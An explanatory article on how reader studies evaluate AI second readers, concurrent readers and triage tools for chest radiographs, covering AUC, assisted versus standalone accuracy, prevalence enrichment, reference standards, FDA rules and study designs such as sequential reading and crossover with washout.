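# Radiologist user studies of AI second readers and triage tools for chest radiographs

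## Chest radiograph AI and the purpose of reader studies

A chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, is a flat image of the heart, lungs and ribs that doctors use to look for pneumonia, fluid, collapsed lungs, tumours and other problems. Several companies sell artificial intelligence (AI) software that analyses these images and passes its results to radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images. A reader study tests whether the software changes clinicians' decisions and whether those changes are improvements. Clinicians interpret a fixed set of images under two or more conditions, usually with and without the software, and researchers score their answers against a reference standard, such as an expert panel's verdict, a CT scan or the patient's later diagnosis.

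### The image and the reading

An X-ray tube sends a beam through the chest to a detector on the far side. Air lets most of the beam through and looks dark, while bone and fluid absorb more of it and look pale. Healthy lungs are full of air, so they look dark, and disease often appears as a pale patch against them. The patch may be consolidation (lung whose air spaces have filled with fluid or pus), a pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) or a nodule (a rounded spot up to about three centimetres across). A pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around the lung) appears instead as a dark rim without lung markings, with a very thin line at its inner edge.

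Chest radiographs are hard to read because they project the whole depth of the chest onto one plane. Ribs, collarbones, blood vessels, heart and diaphragm all overlap lung somewhere in the picture. A small tumour behind the heart may only slightly lighten an area that was already pale, and a blood vessel that points straight at the detector can look like a nodule. Radiologists can miss even large abnormalities. In one case shown in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Clears Gleamer ChestView AI Software for CXR*, only two of 12 radiologists detected a mass beside the spine when they read without AI. The case illustrates a product announcement, so someone presumably chose it for its difficulty, and it doesn't show how often such misses happen.

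A radiologist opens each examination from a worklist, the queue of unread images, together with the referring doctor's question. Most radiologists search the image in a habitual order, compare it with earlier ones, and decide whether each unusual area is disease, an old scar or an effect of overlapping structures. They then dictate a report that lists the findings and draws a conclusion, perhaps with advice to order a CT scan. A radiologist can miss an abnormality by never looking at it, by looking at it briefly and moving on, or by noticing it and dismissing it as harmless. An AI-drawn box around a nodule should help considerably if the radiologist overlooked it while searching, but may do little if the radiologist has already examined it and decided that it is a scar.

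### What the software shows, and when

The simplest AI output is a label that names a finding, such as "pneumothorax". Many tools add a score for how strongly the image suggests that finding. Others draw a box around the suspicious area or lay a heatmap over the image, with the strongest colours where the AI locates the abnormality. According to its US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) record, VisiRad XR marks regions that may be nodules or masses between 6 and 60 millimetres across. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a broader tool that locates nodules, consolidation, abnormalities of the pleural space, and abnormalities of the central chest and lung roots.

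The newest kind of output is draft report text, which Aidoc's First Read writes from the radiograph. Imaging Technology News reported that the FDA gave First Read a Breakthrough Device Designation in June 2026. This status speeds up development and review but does not permit sale.

The same output can enter the work in four ways, and the timing matters as much as the content.

A *second reader* shows its output after the radiologist has formed a first opinion. The radiologist therefore reads the image once independently, but has to look again once the marks appear.

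A *concurrent reader* shows its output from the start of the reading. This may save time, but the radiologist never forms an opinion independently of the AI. ChestView US, from the French company Gleamer, works this way.

A *triage tool* reorders the queue so that radiologists read flagged images first. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA summaries, one such tool, qXR-PTX-PE, checks for pleural effusion and pneumothorax and attaches its result to the whole case in the worklist, without marking any part of the image. A radiologist still reads every image. The tool can help a patient only by shortening the wait, and moving one image up the queue moves others down.

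*Deferral* is a rule under which the AI withholds its answer on some cases and leaves them to the radiologist. Its answers on the remaining cases may serve as advice to the radiologist or stand alone with no radiologist involved, and these two arrangements carry very different risks.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

Suppose a radiologist rates 150 radiographs for the presence of a lung nodule, and CT scans later show that 50 of the patients have one. The counts below are invented.

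| Radiologist's rating | Patients with a nodule (50) | Patients without (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Surely a nodule | 25 | 5 |
| Probably a nodule | 15 | 15 |
| Probably no nodule | 7 | 30 |
| Surely no nodule | 3 | 50 |

If she orders a CT scan whenever a nodule seems at least probable, she catches 25 + 15 = 40 of the 50 nodules. Her *sensitivity*, the share of diseased patients she calls positive, is 80%. She orders no scan for 30 + 50 = 80 of the 100 healthy patients, so her *specificity*, the share of healthy patients she calls negative, is also 80%.

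A more cautious but equally skilled colleague might order a scan for everyone except the "surely no nodule" group. He would catch 47 of the 50 nodules (94%) but spare only 50 of the 100 healthy patients a scan. Someone who acted only on "surely a nodule" would have a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) joins these points, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) on the horizontal.

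The area under the curve, or *AUC*, has a direct meaning. Pick one diseased and one healthy patient at random, and write S_D and S_H for their ratings. Then

AUC = P(S_D > S_H) + ½ · P(S_D = S_H).

The table contains 50 × 100 = 5,000 such pairs. The diseased patient has the higher rating in 3,925 of them, and 710 are ties, which count as half, so the AUC is (3,925 + 355) / 5,000 = 0.856. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

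AUC is attractive because it separates a reader's ability to tell cases apart from her willingness to call a case positive. But it summarizes performance across all thresholds, and no clinic uses them all at once. In its guidance on testing detection aids, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), FDA recommends an ROC measure for the main analysis, reported alongside sensitivity and specificity. The agency wants those two figures to come from an explicit clinical decision, such as whether to recall the patient, rather than from a threshold applied to the ratings afterwards.

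Ordinary AUC also doesn't account for location. A radiologist who misses a nodule in the right lung but flags a harmless scar in the left gets the same score as one who finds the nodule. Variants such as the free-response ROC curve account for location by plotting sensitivity against the number of false marks per image.

### The AI's accuracy and its user's accuracy

*Standalone accuracy* is how well the AI performs by itself, and *assisted accuracy* is how well a clinician performs with the AI's output in view. An AI with excellent standalone accuracy can still improve a clinician's accuracy only modestly.

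For example, Chest-CAD, a detection aid that the FDA cleared in 2021, had a nearly perfect AUC when tested alone, while clinicians who used it on a different set of cases improved their AUC by about 0.06. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US rules from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, gives the AI alone an AUC of 0.976 on 20,000 radiographs. In the reader study, 24 clinicians interpreted 238 cases, and Innolitics lists their AUC as 0.836 without the tool and 0.894 with it. Their sensitivity rose from 75.7% to 85.6% and their specificity from 84.3% to 87.0%. Because the two sets of cases differ, the gap between 0.976 and 0.894 doesn't measure how much good advice the readers failed to use.

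Used alone, ChestView US (2025) reached AUCs between 0.920 and 0.973, depending on the type of finding. Innolitics reports that in a study of 240 cases, the tool raised the AUC of emergency physicians by 0.158 and that of radiologists by 0.057. The emergency physicians gained almost three times as much from the same AI, presumably because the radiologists had less to learn from it.

A little arithmetic shows where the gains and losses come from. Take 100 yes-or-no cases of which a radiologist alone gets 80 right and the AI alone gets 90 right. Let *g* be the number of cases on which she is wrong and the AI is right, and *h* the number on which she is right and the AI is wrong. With the AI's advice she corrects a fraction *s* of the first group and gives up her own right answer on a fraction *t* of the second. Then

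assisted score = 80 + s·g − t·h.

If the radiologist and the AI make their mistakes independently, the AI offers 18 good corrections (g) and 8 bad ones (h). The AI's standalone accuracy is 90% throughout, but the radiologist's score with it depends on which corrections she accepts. If she takes half of the good ones (s = 0.5) and a quarter of the bad ones (t = 0.25), she scores 80 + 9 − 2 = 87, which is better than her unaided score but worse than the AI's. If she follows the AI everywhere, she scores 90 and her training contributes nothing. If she takes every good correction and no bad ones, she scores 98. If she takes a fifth of the good corrections and three fifths of the bad ones, she scores about 79, slightly worse than she would without the AI.

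A low *s* is under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. A high *t* is over-reliance, which researchers often attribute to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. The third factor is how much the AI's errors overlap with the radiologist's. If the AI's ten mistakes all fall among the radiologist's twenty, *g* is 10 and *h* is 0, and she cannot score above 90 even with ideal judgement. On the ten cases that both get wrong, the AI agrees with her, so she has no reason to look again. An AI that finds the obvious pneumothorax but misses the nodule behind the heart can have excellent standalone results and still be of little use to a radiologist who makes the same mistakes.

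The formula simplifies in treating *s* and *t* as fixed, for instance, when they surely depend on how the advice looks. The FDA guidance lists several things that may matter: when the marks appear, their size and shape, how many there are, and whether the user knows which abnormalities the tool looks for. Measuring these effects requires a study in which clinicians use the tool, because the AI's own test results don't capture them.

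### What the US regulator asks for

US law reflects the same distinction: the current federal rules (eCFR) put detection aids and triage software in separate classes with different burdens of proof. Under sections 892.2070 and 892.2090, makers of detection aids must present results showing that the device improves reader performance in the intended population. Testing may include standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study, "as applicable". The FDA commonly recommends studies in which many readers interpret many cases, according to an industry petition that the American College of Radiology (ACR) summarised. Section 892.2090, which covers tools that both detect and characterise disease, adds that the test readers must match the intended users in training, certification and years of experience.

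For triage software, section 892.2080 instead requires the maker to prove "effective triage", for example by showing that the designated clinicians review urgent images sooner. It does not require the maker to show that anyone reads more accurately. The software may not mark a location in the image or remove a case from the queue.

The evidence for qXR-PTX-PE therefore differs from that for Chest-CAD. Innolitics lists an AUC of 0.989 for each of the software's two findings, on 613 scans for pneumothorax and 1,070 for pleural effusion, and an average processing time of 10 seconds. That time doesn't include how long a flagged image then waits in a busy department's queue. Measuring that wait requires a trial in working hospitals, such as LungIMPACT.

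Neither class covers software that decides some radiographs alone and defers the rest to a radiologist, so such software would need another route to the market. Section 892.2070 describes a device that does not replace a qualified radiologist's review, and section 892.2080 keeps every case in the queue.

The AI company Harrison.ai challenged these requirements by asking the FDA to let manufacturers with an earlier clearance release certain new detection, diagnosis and triage products without premarket review. The agency refused on April 1, 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA rejected the petition's claim that radiologists readily notice when such a device goes wrong. It answered that a patient's true disease state may not be known until after the AI's output has led to a misdiagnosis. This is a strong argument for reader studies in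 general, because radiologists at work seldom learn which advice was wrong, whereas researchers have a reference standard for every case in the test set.

Draft reports fit the existing scheme less well, because a paragraph of text can be wrong in many more ways than a box marking a finding. On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It outlines a possible two-part evaluation, with benchmark tests of the device followed by clinical confirmation. The agency is taking comments until October 19.

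### What a reader study has to answer

Reader studies usually compare clinicians using the tool with the same kind of clinician working without it. For AI second readers, the FDA also accepts a comparison with double reading by two clinicians, which is a harder test. Anyone who looks at a radiograph twice may find something new, so part of a second reader's apparent benefit could come from the extra look rather than the AI.

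The study of qXR-Detect, another detection aid, had 18 readers, whom Innolitics describes as a mix of radiologists, emergency physicians and family doctors. Results with ChestView US differed widely between two professions, so an average over such a group could be misleading for a hospital where only radiologists read the images.

Most patients in a routine queue do not have the disease being studied, so researchers usually add diseased cases to reader studies and sometimes deliberately choose hard ones. The FDA warns in its guidance that this enrichment will probably change how readers perform. A trial in ordinary practice avoids the problem, but the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) noted in its comments on the Harrison.ai petition that prospective trials of medical AI remain "relatively lacking".

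The size of qXR-Detect's benefit depends on the measure, even with the same readers and the same 301 cases. The readers' AUC rose by only 0.025, from 0.847 to 0.872, but they gained 0.061 on a measure that also takes location into account. Innolitics adds that their false positives fell from 0.42 to 0.33 per image. A department worried about missed cancers would still want to see the sensitivity, and one short of CT appointments would probably look first at the false positives.

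## Choosing the cases, the AI output and the reference standard

The result of a reader study also depends on the radiographs, AI output and reference standard that researchers choose before anyone reads an image. These choices can make the same tool look valuable or useless.

### How many of the patients are ill

The most realistic set of cases is a consecutive one, such as every chest radiograph a department took in March. But if 0.6% of those patients have the disease in question, researchers need more than 8,000 radiographs to collect 50 diseased cases, and few could pay a dozen radiologists to read that many images twice. So they enrich the set with diseased cases, to very different degrees. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025), a systematic review, covers chest X-ray studies with 118 nodule-positive images to 51 negative ones,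 147 cancer images to 234 normal ones, and 75 to 346, so the diseased share ranges from 18% to 70%.

Enrichment by itself leaves sensitivity and specificity alone, because each describes only the diseased or only the healthy patients. It does change how often a flag is right. If *p* is the *prevalence*, the share of patients who have the disease, then

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

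Take an AI tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 10,000 patients.

| | Half have the disease | 0.6% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients with a flag | 4,000 | 48 |
| Healthy patients with a flag | 500 | 994 |
| Share of flags that are right | 89% | 4.6% |
| Diseased patients without a flag | 1,000 | 12 |
| Healthy patients without a flag | 4,500 | 8,946 |
| Share of unflagged patients with disease | 18% | 0.13% |

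In the enriched set, a radiologist who accepts every flag is right eight times out of nine. At a prevalence of 0.6%, the same tool produces about 21 false alarms for each correct flag. After a few weeks, she may well start to dismiss flags without looking properly, including the rare correct one. An enriched study can't reveal this habit, because its readers don't experience weeks of mostly false alarms. It also makes a missing flag look more dangerous than it is in practice, where only about one unflagged patient in 750 has the disease.

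Prevalence may also change how readers judge the image itself. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Clinical Impact of 939 Chest Radiographs* summarises an argument by Kundel that readers who see little disease unconsciously become more reluctant to report it. The summary cites screening studies for lung cancer and tuberculosis, in which readers made fewer false alarms but also found fewer real cases. A mammography experiment, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), supports the link between low prevalence and missed cases. Researchers added test cases to the normal workload of a 14-radiologist practice, which raised the cancer rate only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The practice missed a larger share of cancers than six of its radiologists did when reading a laboratory set in which cancer was much more common.

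The evidence from chest radiographs is weaker. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalyses two experiments by Reed and colleagues in which 22 experienced radiologists read 30 radiographs, 15 of them abnormal. The researchers varied only the number of abnormal images they told readers to expect: 9, 15 or 22. Average time on a normal image rose from 8–10 seconds when readers were told to expect 9 to 17–18 seconds when they were told to expect 22. Accuracy apparently did not change. Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, describe the earlier eye-tracking work on chest radiographs as finding longer scrutiny but no difference in accuracy. However, a modest difference would be easy to miss with 30 images, and being told how many abnormal images to expect is different from spending months reading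 images of mostly healthy patients.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) treats the prevalence effect as a shift in the reader's criterion, the amount of evidence she needs before calling an image abnormal. Its researchers tested remedies in the laboratory, mainly with baggage X-rays, and most failed. A short round of practice on high-prevalence images with full feedback, before a low-prevalence block, seemed to help. An enriched reader study with a training round looks like that remedy. If its readers are unusually alert both with and without the AI, the comparison is still fair, but the AI has fewer missed cases to catch than it would in routine practice.

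### Hard cases and hidden regions

A set full of obvious disease leaves the AI nothing to improve, so researchers often want difficult cases, but how they select them can bias the results. If they collect cancers that radiologists originally missed, unaided readers will do badly and almost any AI will look helpful. Collecting cases that the AI got wrong will make its advice look harmful.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used two sets of cases to test eight systems on yes-or-no questions, such as whether pneumonia is present. Five were vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and produce text. Two were language models that received only the question, and one was a classifier that received only the image. Three board-certified radiologists answered the same kind of question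 without AI help, so the study compares radiologists with software and doesn't test assisted reading.

Their balanced set had 200 cases, 100 with one of eight findings and 100 without. The researchers drew the cases at random within each finding, regardless of how the models had done on them. Two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. False alarms account for much of the gap. The systems that made real use of the image answered Yes on 40% to 49% of the cases without the finding.

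The difficulty-stratified set had 80 cases, all with the finding. The researchers chose 40 that at least three of four models got right, 12 that two got right and 28 that at most one got right. The three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%. Because the set had no healthy cases, accuracy on it is almost no evidence of skill. One of the models, LLaVA-Med-7B, scored 100% because it answers Yes whatever the image and Yes was always correct. A language model that received no radiographs scored 83.8%, more than any of the radiologists.

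Selecting images by the models' answers seems to have made the set hard for people too. The two radiologists who read both sets detected 86% and 90% of the findings on the diseased half of the balanced set, but 73.8% and 58.8% on the difficulty-stratified set. Either the models fail on images that are hard for everyone, or some of the images they fail on have doubtful labels.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether systems used the radiograph at all by keeping the question the same and swapping in another patient's image, for which the opposite answer was correct. LLaVA-Med-7B changed none of its originally correct answers. Four systems changed between 48% and 60% of theirs, so they kept roughly half of their answers although these were now wrong.

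For each diseased case in the balanced set, the researchers also blacked out the region that a radiologist had earlier boxed as the evidence, then asked again. A changed answer might mean that the reader needed the hidden evidence, or just that a black rectangle is distracting. So they added controls with a rectangle of the same size in a far corner, or at a matched position, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest. Hiding the marked region changed 38.4% of the first radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of the second's. The corner rectangle changed 4.7% of the first radiologist's and none of the second's. Only the first radiologist saw the matched version, which changed 9.3%. The rectangle itself therefore has a small distracting effect. For the image-and-text models that used the radiograph, hiding the marked region changed 20.5% to 27.7% of correct answers, which falls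 between the two radiologists' results.

The researchers had asked the radiologists to judge from whatever remained visible, and one radiologist rated only half of the 100 boxes as covering the main location of the finding. This may explain why even 38.4% seems low for people who have lost the evidence. On the 50 cases where that radiologist judged the main location covered, the figures rise to 62.2% and 24.4%. The design was also flawed because rectangles appeared only on images with the finding, so a reader who noticed the pattern could have answered Yes to every image that had one.

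### Clinical history and earlier images

Radiologists at work have the referring doctor's question and the patient's earlier images, which most AI tools lack. A study that leaves these out tends to make the AI look better relative to radiologists.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, use the example of an opacity that could be fluid, pus or blood to show why clinical history matters. A persistent cough suggests pneumonia, and without one cancer becomes more likely. In their experiment, 227 radiologists read some cases with the clinical history (the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results) and others without it. The history improved their diagnoses. However, the experts who set the reference standard had also read it, so part of the gain may come from the radiologists having the same information as the experts.

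The researchers included only patients who had no earlier images, so no reader missed a comparison that she would normally make. The results therefore don't cover one of the most common tasks in chest radiology, deciding whether a spot has grown since last year.

### Real and simulated AI output

Agarwal and colleagues showed their readers the actual probabilities from CheXpert, a research model from 2019 trained on 224,316 radiographs. The model is old now, but its errors are those of a working model, and the readers could study its output on fifty example patients before they began. But researchers can't control which errors a real model makes, or how many. A model that is 90% accurate makes ten errors in 100 cases. Perhaps three of those are missed disease, which is too few to establish much about how radiologists respond to a miss.

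With simulated AI, researchers write the advice themselves and decide where it will be wrong. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs four times between September 2020 and January 2022. Each time, they said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT. The first session had no AI, and the other three had sham AI results that were wrong on 12 cases (eight false positives and four false negatives). Every radiologist saw the same 12 errors, so the researchers could compare each radiologist's answers on those images with and without the wrong advice. Simulation also makes very short experiments practical, such as Prinster and colleagues' study of AI explanations, which used eight cases.

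Errors that researchers invent may not look like a real model's errors. A real model often goes wrong where the image is confusing, for instance where a rib crosses a vessel, and a radiologist may find the same spot confusing. If researchers draw a false box on plainly healthy lung, readers will reject it easily and the study will underestimate over-reliance. If they falsify the advice only on the hardest images, the study will overestimate it. Studies that use simulated advice are good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but much weaker evidence of how often a given product will do so.

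A middle course is to use a real model but select cases by whether its answers are correct. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, did this with 50 knee radiographs. Their set contained 17 true positives, 18 true negatives, 7 false positives and 8 false negatives from a classifier they had trained. The errors are real, but the researchers chose the 30% error rate, and readers who see that many errors may trust the tool less than they otherwise would.

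### What counts as the right answer

The easiest reference standard to obtain is the report that a radiologist wrote at the time. For large public collections, software converts these reports into labels, which can differ from the labels radiologists would give the images. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) addresses this mismatch. In that study, one radiologist labelled the reports without seeing the images, and a panel of radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports or the patients' histories. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked 120 images from each of two such collections. When they rejected the label "No Finding", they most often saw an enlarged heart or a pleural effusion. The questions in the vision-language study also rest on labels from reports, so label errors may explain some of the 14% and 18% of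 its radiologists' answers that were marked wrong on the balanced set.

A clinical report is a particularly awkward standard for a second reader, because if the AI marks a nodule that the reporting radiologist overlooked, the mark counts as a false positive. *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* (2023), a study of UK radiographs, scored the same AI output against two standards for a similar reason. The standard for nodules was the clinical report. The standard for cancer was the diagnosis of the hospital's lung cancer team, up to six months after the last radiograph, and a mark in the wrong place counted as a miss.

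A later diagnosis doesn't depend on what the first radiologist saw, but the tumour may have been invisible on the original radiograph. Blaming a reader for missing it would then be unfair. In the UK study, a thoracic radiologist therefore checked whether the abnormality was visible on each cancer patient's radiograph. Using CT as the reference standard has the same problem, because CT shows small nodules that a radiograph cannot.

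Using CT or later diagnosis as the reference standard also creates a *selective labels* problem, because only patients whom someone already suspected of disease get the definitive test. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a nodule. Radiologists send 170 patients for CT, of whom 80 have a nodule and 90 do not. The AI flags 72 of the 80 patients whose nodules the radiologists suspected, but only eight of the 20 whose nodules they missed. It also flags 45 of the 90 patients without a nodule who had a CT, and 45 of the 810 who did not have one. This pattern is plausible because images that are hard for radiologists tend to be hard for the AI too, and patients without a nodule who get a CT tend to have suspicious-looking images.

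| | All 1,000 patients | The 170 with a CT |
|---|---|---|
| AI sensitivity | 80 of 100 (80%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| AI specificity | 810 of 900 (90%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |

Neither figure from the CT group is close to its true value. Worse, the eight nodules that only the AI found are missing from the data, and these are the cases for which a hospital would buy a second reader. If researchers treat everyone without a CT as healthy, they count these nodules as false positives. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the machine-learning account of this problem to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. Begg and Greenes had already described it in medicine in 1983, as verification bias.

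An expert panel avoids the problem because it can judge every case, suspected or not. For some findings there is hardly an alternative to a panel. Agarwal and colleagues point out that only imaging, surgery or an autopsy can establish that a heart is enlarged. Many studies combine methods. *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* (2023) used the consensus of two experienced radiologists, plus laboratory tests and follow-up where applicable. Its 204 radiologists reached an AUC of 0.96, and the AI models reached 0.87. A standard based largely on radiologists' opinions may favour radiologists somewhat, because the readers and the panel learned the same habits.

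### Where the panel draws the line

A panel also needs a rule for combining several opinions into one answer. If five experts put the probability of pneumonia at 30%, 40%, 45%, 60% and 90%, a majority vote says the patient doesn't have it, because only two of the five think it more likely than not. Agarwal and colleagues instead average five radiologists' probabilities and set the threshold at 50%. Under their rule the patient does have pneumonia, because the average is 53%. A reader who says "pneumonia" would therefore be marked wrong under the first rule and right under the second.

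Baltay and colleagues measured how much this can matter. Their readers were 51 high-school students looking for osteoarthritis in the knee, so the results are weak evidence about radiologists, but the scoring problem is the same. Against the labels of the public collection, AI advice raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a clearly significant gain. The researchers then asked a radiologist and two residents to grade the same 50 images, and this panel put 23 of them in a borderline grade between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the effect was no longer significant in the main test. With the panel's grades, the effect was also not significant on all 50 images, whether the borderline knees counted as healthy or as diseased. The original gain had come mostly from the borderline images, on which the AI moved students' answers towards the collection's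 labels.

Over-reliance also halved, from 15.6% to 7.8% of decisions, although no student had changed an answer. Just over half of that drop came from removing the borderline images and the rest from relabelling. The type of error students seemed to make also depended on how borderline knees were labelled. When these knees were counted as healthy, most of the wrong advice students accepted was false alarms (247 of 354 decisions), but when they were counted as diseased, all the wrong advice students accepted was missed disease (533 decisions).

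These data cannot show whether the panel's labels or the public collection's are nearer the truth, so we can't conclude from the panel's labels that the benefit was false. The panel members agreed only modestly with each other on healthy against diseased (kappa 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they graded more severely than the public collection.

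## Comparing reading with AI and reading without it

After settling the cases and the correct answers, researchers still have to decide who reads each image with the AI, who reads it without, and in what order. A radiologist who reads the same image both ways may be influenced the second time by her first reading. If different radiologists read it with and without the AI, their results may differ simply because one is better. With any of the usual designs, researchers accept some of these problems to avoid others.

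| Design | What stays the same | What can distort the comparison | Use it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential (unaided, then aided at one sitting) | Reader, image and day | The second look | Second reader |
| Crossover with washout | Reader and image | Memory, practice, order | Concurrent reader |
| Parallel groups of readers | Images | Differences in skill between the groups | Usually concurrent reader |
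| Factorial (AI combined with another factor) | Depends on how researchers assign the combinations | Few readings for each combination | AI with, say, a clinical history |
| Patients randomised in a working department | Department and period | Few diseased patients; readers know when the AI is on | The department's own routine |

### Two readings at one sitting

In a sequential study, a radiologist records her answer without AI, then sees the AI's output and may change her answer. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive-care doctors gave a first diagnosis for each radiograph, looked at the AI's heatmap immediately afterwards, and recorded a final diagnosis before moving to the next image. Researchers can see exactly which answers changed, and readers don't have to wait a month between readings. The procedure also closely resembles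 how a second reader works in a hospital.

But the AI's output arrives together with a second look at the image, so

aided score − unaided score = effect of the AI + effect of looking again.

To separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second look, researchers need a control arm in which radiologists look again without AI output. Suppose that sensitivity rises from 80% to 87% when the second look comes with AI, and from 80% to 83% when it doesn't (invented figures). The AI then accounts for four of the seven points. Researchers should assign images to the two arms at random and tell readers when the AI is off, because readers could otherwise take a screen without marks to mean that the AI found nothing. The control isn't perfect, since a radiologist with nothing new to look at may simply confirm her first answer.

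A hospital that buys an AI second reader gets both the AI and the second look, so the full seven-point gain is relevant to it. However, three of those points come from the second look alone, which the hospital could have had without buying anything.

Knowing that AI output will follow may also change the first answer. A radiologist may read less carefully because she expects a second chance, which exaggerates the AI's benefit. She may also stick to her first answer because she has already written it down, which understates it.

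*Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues, 2026) used a sequential design to compare two settings of one research AI. The sensitive setting marked anything above a low confidence score, and the strict setting required a higher score. Six radiologists, three of them residents, read radiographs from 375 patients without AI and then with one setting. After a month, they repeated both readings, using the other setting for the one with AI. The order of the settings was randomised, and readers weren't told which one they had.

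For nodules, masses and consolidation, sensitivity rose with AI from 88.7% to 92.0% at the sensitive setting and from 87.9% to 91.1% at the strict one. Specificity fell from 54.8% to 52.3% and from 59.1% to 57.3%, respectively. Reading time fell by 41% at the sensitive setting and 46% at the strict one, but the researchers attribute this mainly to readers viewing the radiographs a second time. They call the comparison of aided and unaided reading exploratory.

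They have more confidence in the comparison between the settings, in which aided specificity was five points higher with the strict setting. However, most of that gap existed before the radiologists saw any AI output for those images. With AI assistance, the six readers together correctly cleared 72 more images under the strict setting than under the sensitive one (812 against 740, out of 1,416 readings). In the unaided readings just before, they had already cleared 61 more (837 against 776), so the setting may account for only 11 of the 72. Its effect could be larger if the AI also influenced the unaided readings. The readings took several sittings, and a radiologist who had just finished a batch with the sensitive setting may have started the next batch more inclined to suspect abnormalities. In that case, the unaided readings are not a clean baseline.

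### Washout, order and counterbalancing

In a crossover study, each radiologist reads each image once with AI and once without, with a washout period between the two readings. The design suits AI tools used as concurrent readers because the AI's output can be on screen from the start of the aided session. It also removes the effect of an immediate second look, but only if the washout period is long enough for radiologists to forget the images.

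Researchers have left very different intervals between readings. *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy*, which compared computer monitors, used one week. *Bringing light to the reading room*, which compared bright and dim rooms, used more than six months. A gap of at least a month is common, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*.

Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, measured how much radiologists remember. Their readers reported on ten chest radiographs without knowing that a memory test would follow. At least a day later, and typically after about 35 hours, they saw follow-up radiographs of six of those patients mixed with radiographs of six new patients. The 33 readers in the main analysis said they remembered 50.0% of the returning patients, but also 20.2% of the patients they had never seen.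 If readers guessed at the same rate for patients they had really forgotten, the share *r* that they truly recognised satisfies

r + (1 − r) × 0.202 = 0.500,

which gives r ≈ 0.37.

That is probably too high for most crossover studies, where readers see hundreds of images and wait weeks between readings. But a crossover study shows the identical image again, which should be easier to recognise than a follow-up. Radiologists may also recognise a patient without remembering their own earlier answer. Those who do remember it will tend to repeat it, which makes the AI's effect look smaller than it is.

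A washout period doesn't remove the effect of practice, because by the second session readers know the software, the answer form and the kind of case to expect. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, a review of studies on CT and chest X-rays, describes 19 studies in which observers read first without AI and then, after a washout, with it. Because the order was fixed, any improvement from practice is counted as a benefit of the AI.

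Studies can separate the effect of the AI from the effect of practice by *counterbalancing*, in which half the readers start with the AI and half without it. In an invented example, the AI adds 3 points to a reader's score and practice adds 4.

| | First session | Second session | With AI minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Without AI: 80 | With AI: 87 | +7 |
| Group 2 | With AI: 83 | Without AI: 84 | −1 |

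The true effect of the AI is 3, the average of +7 and −1. A study with only the first group would have reported 7.

Counterbalancing works only if practice helps both groups equally. Suppose the second group learns from the AI's marks to check behind the heart, and this adds another 2 points when they later read without the AI. Their unaided score is then 86, their difference is −3, and the average difference across the two groups drops to 2. Some researchers put the unaided session first to avoid this carry-over, but then they can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of practice.

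A study summarised by the European Society of Radiology used the fixed order. Five attending radiologists and three residents read 519 lung screening radiographs without AI, then with it four weeks later. The residents' recommendations for a chest CT rose from 54.7% to 70.2%. The AI may well have caused most of that rise, but a general drift towards recommending more scans would have produced the same result. The sham-advice experiment by Bernstein and colleagues has the same weakness.

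Researchers can also balance the order more finely. In *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, five trainee radiologists read the same radiographs with three kinds of AI display. The researchers randomised the order of the displays separately for each reader and radiograph, and reshuffled the images for every session. Reshuffling also helps limit the effect of fatigue on the results. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, describe a "vigilance decrement", a loss of sensitivity or a rise in specificity as a repetitive visual task goes on. If the same difficult images always come at the end of the session, tired readers will always do badly on them.

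### Different readers, or different images

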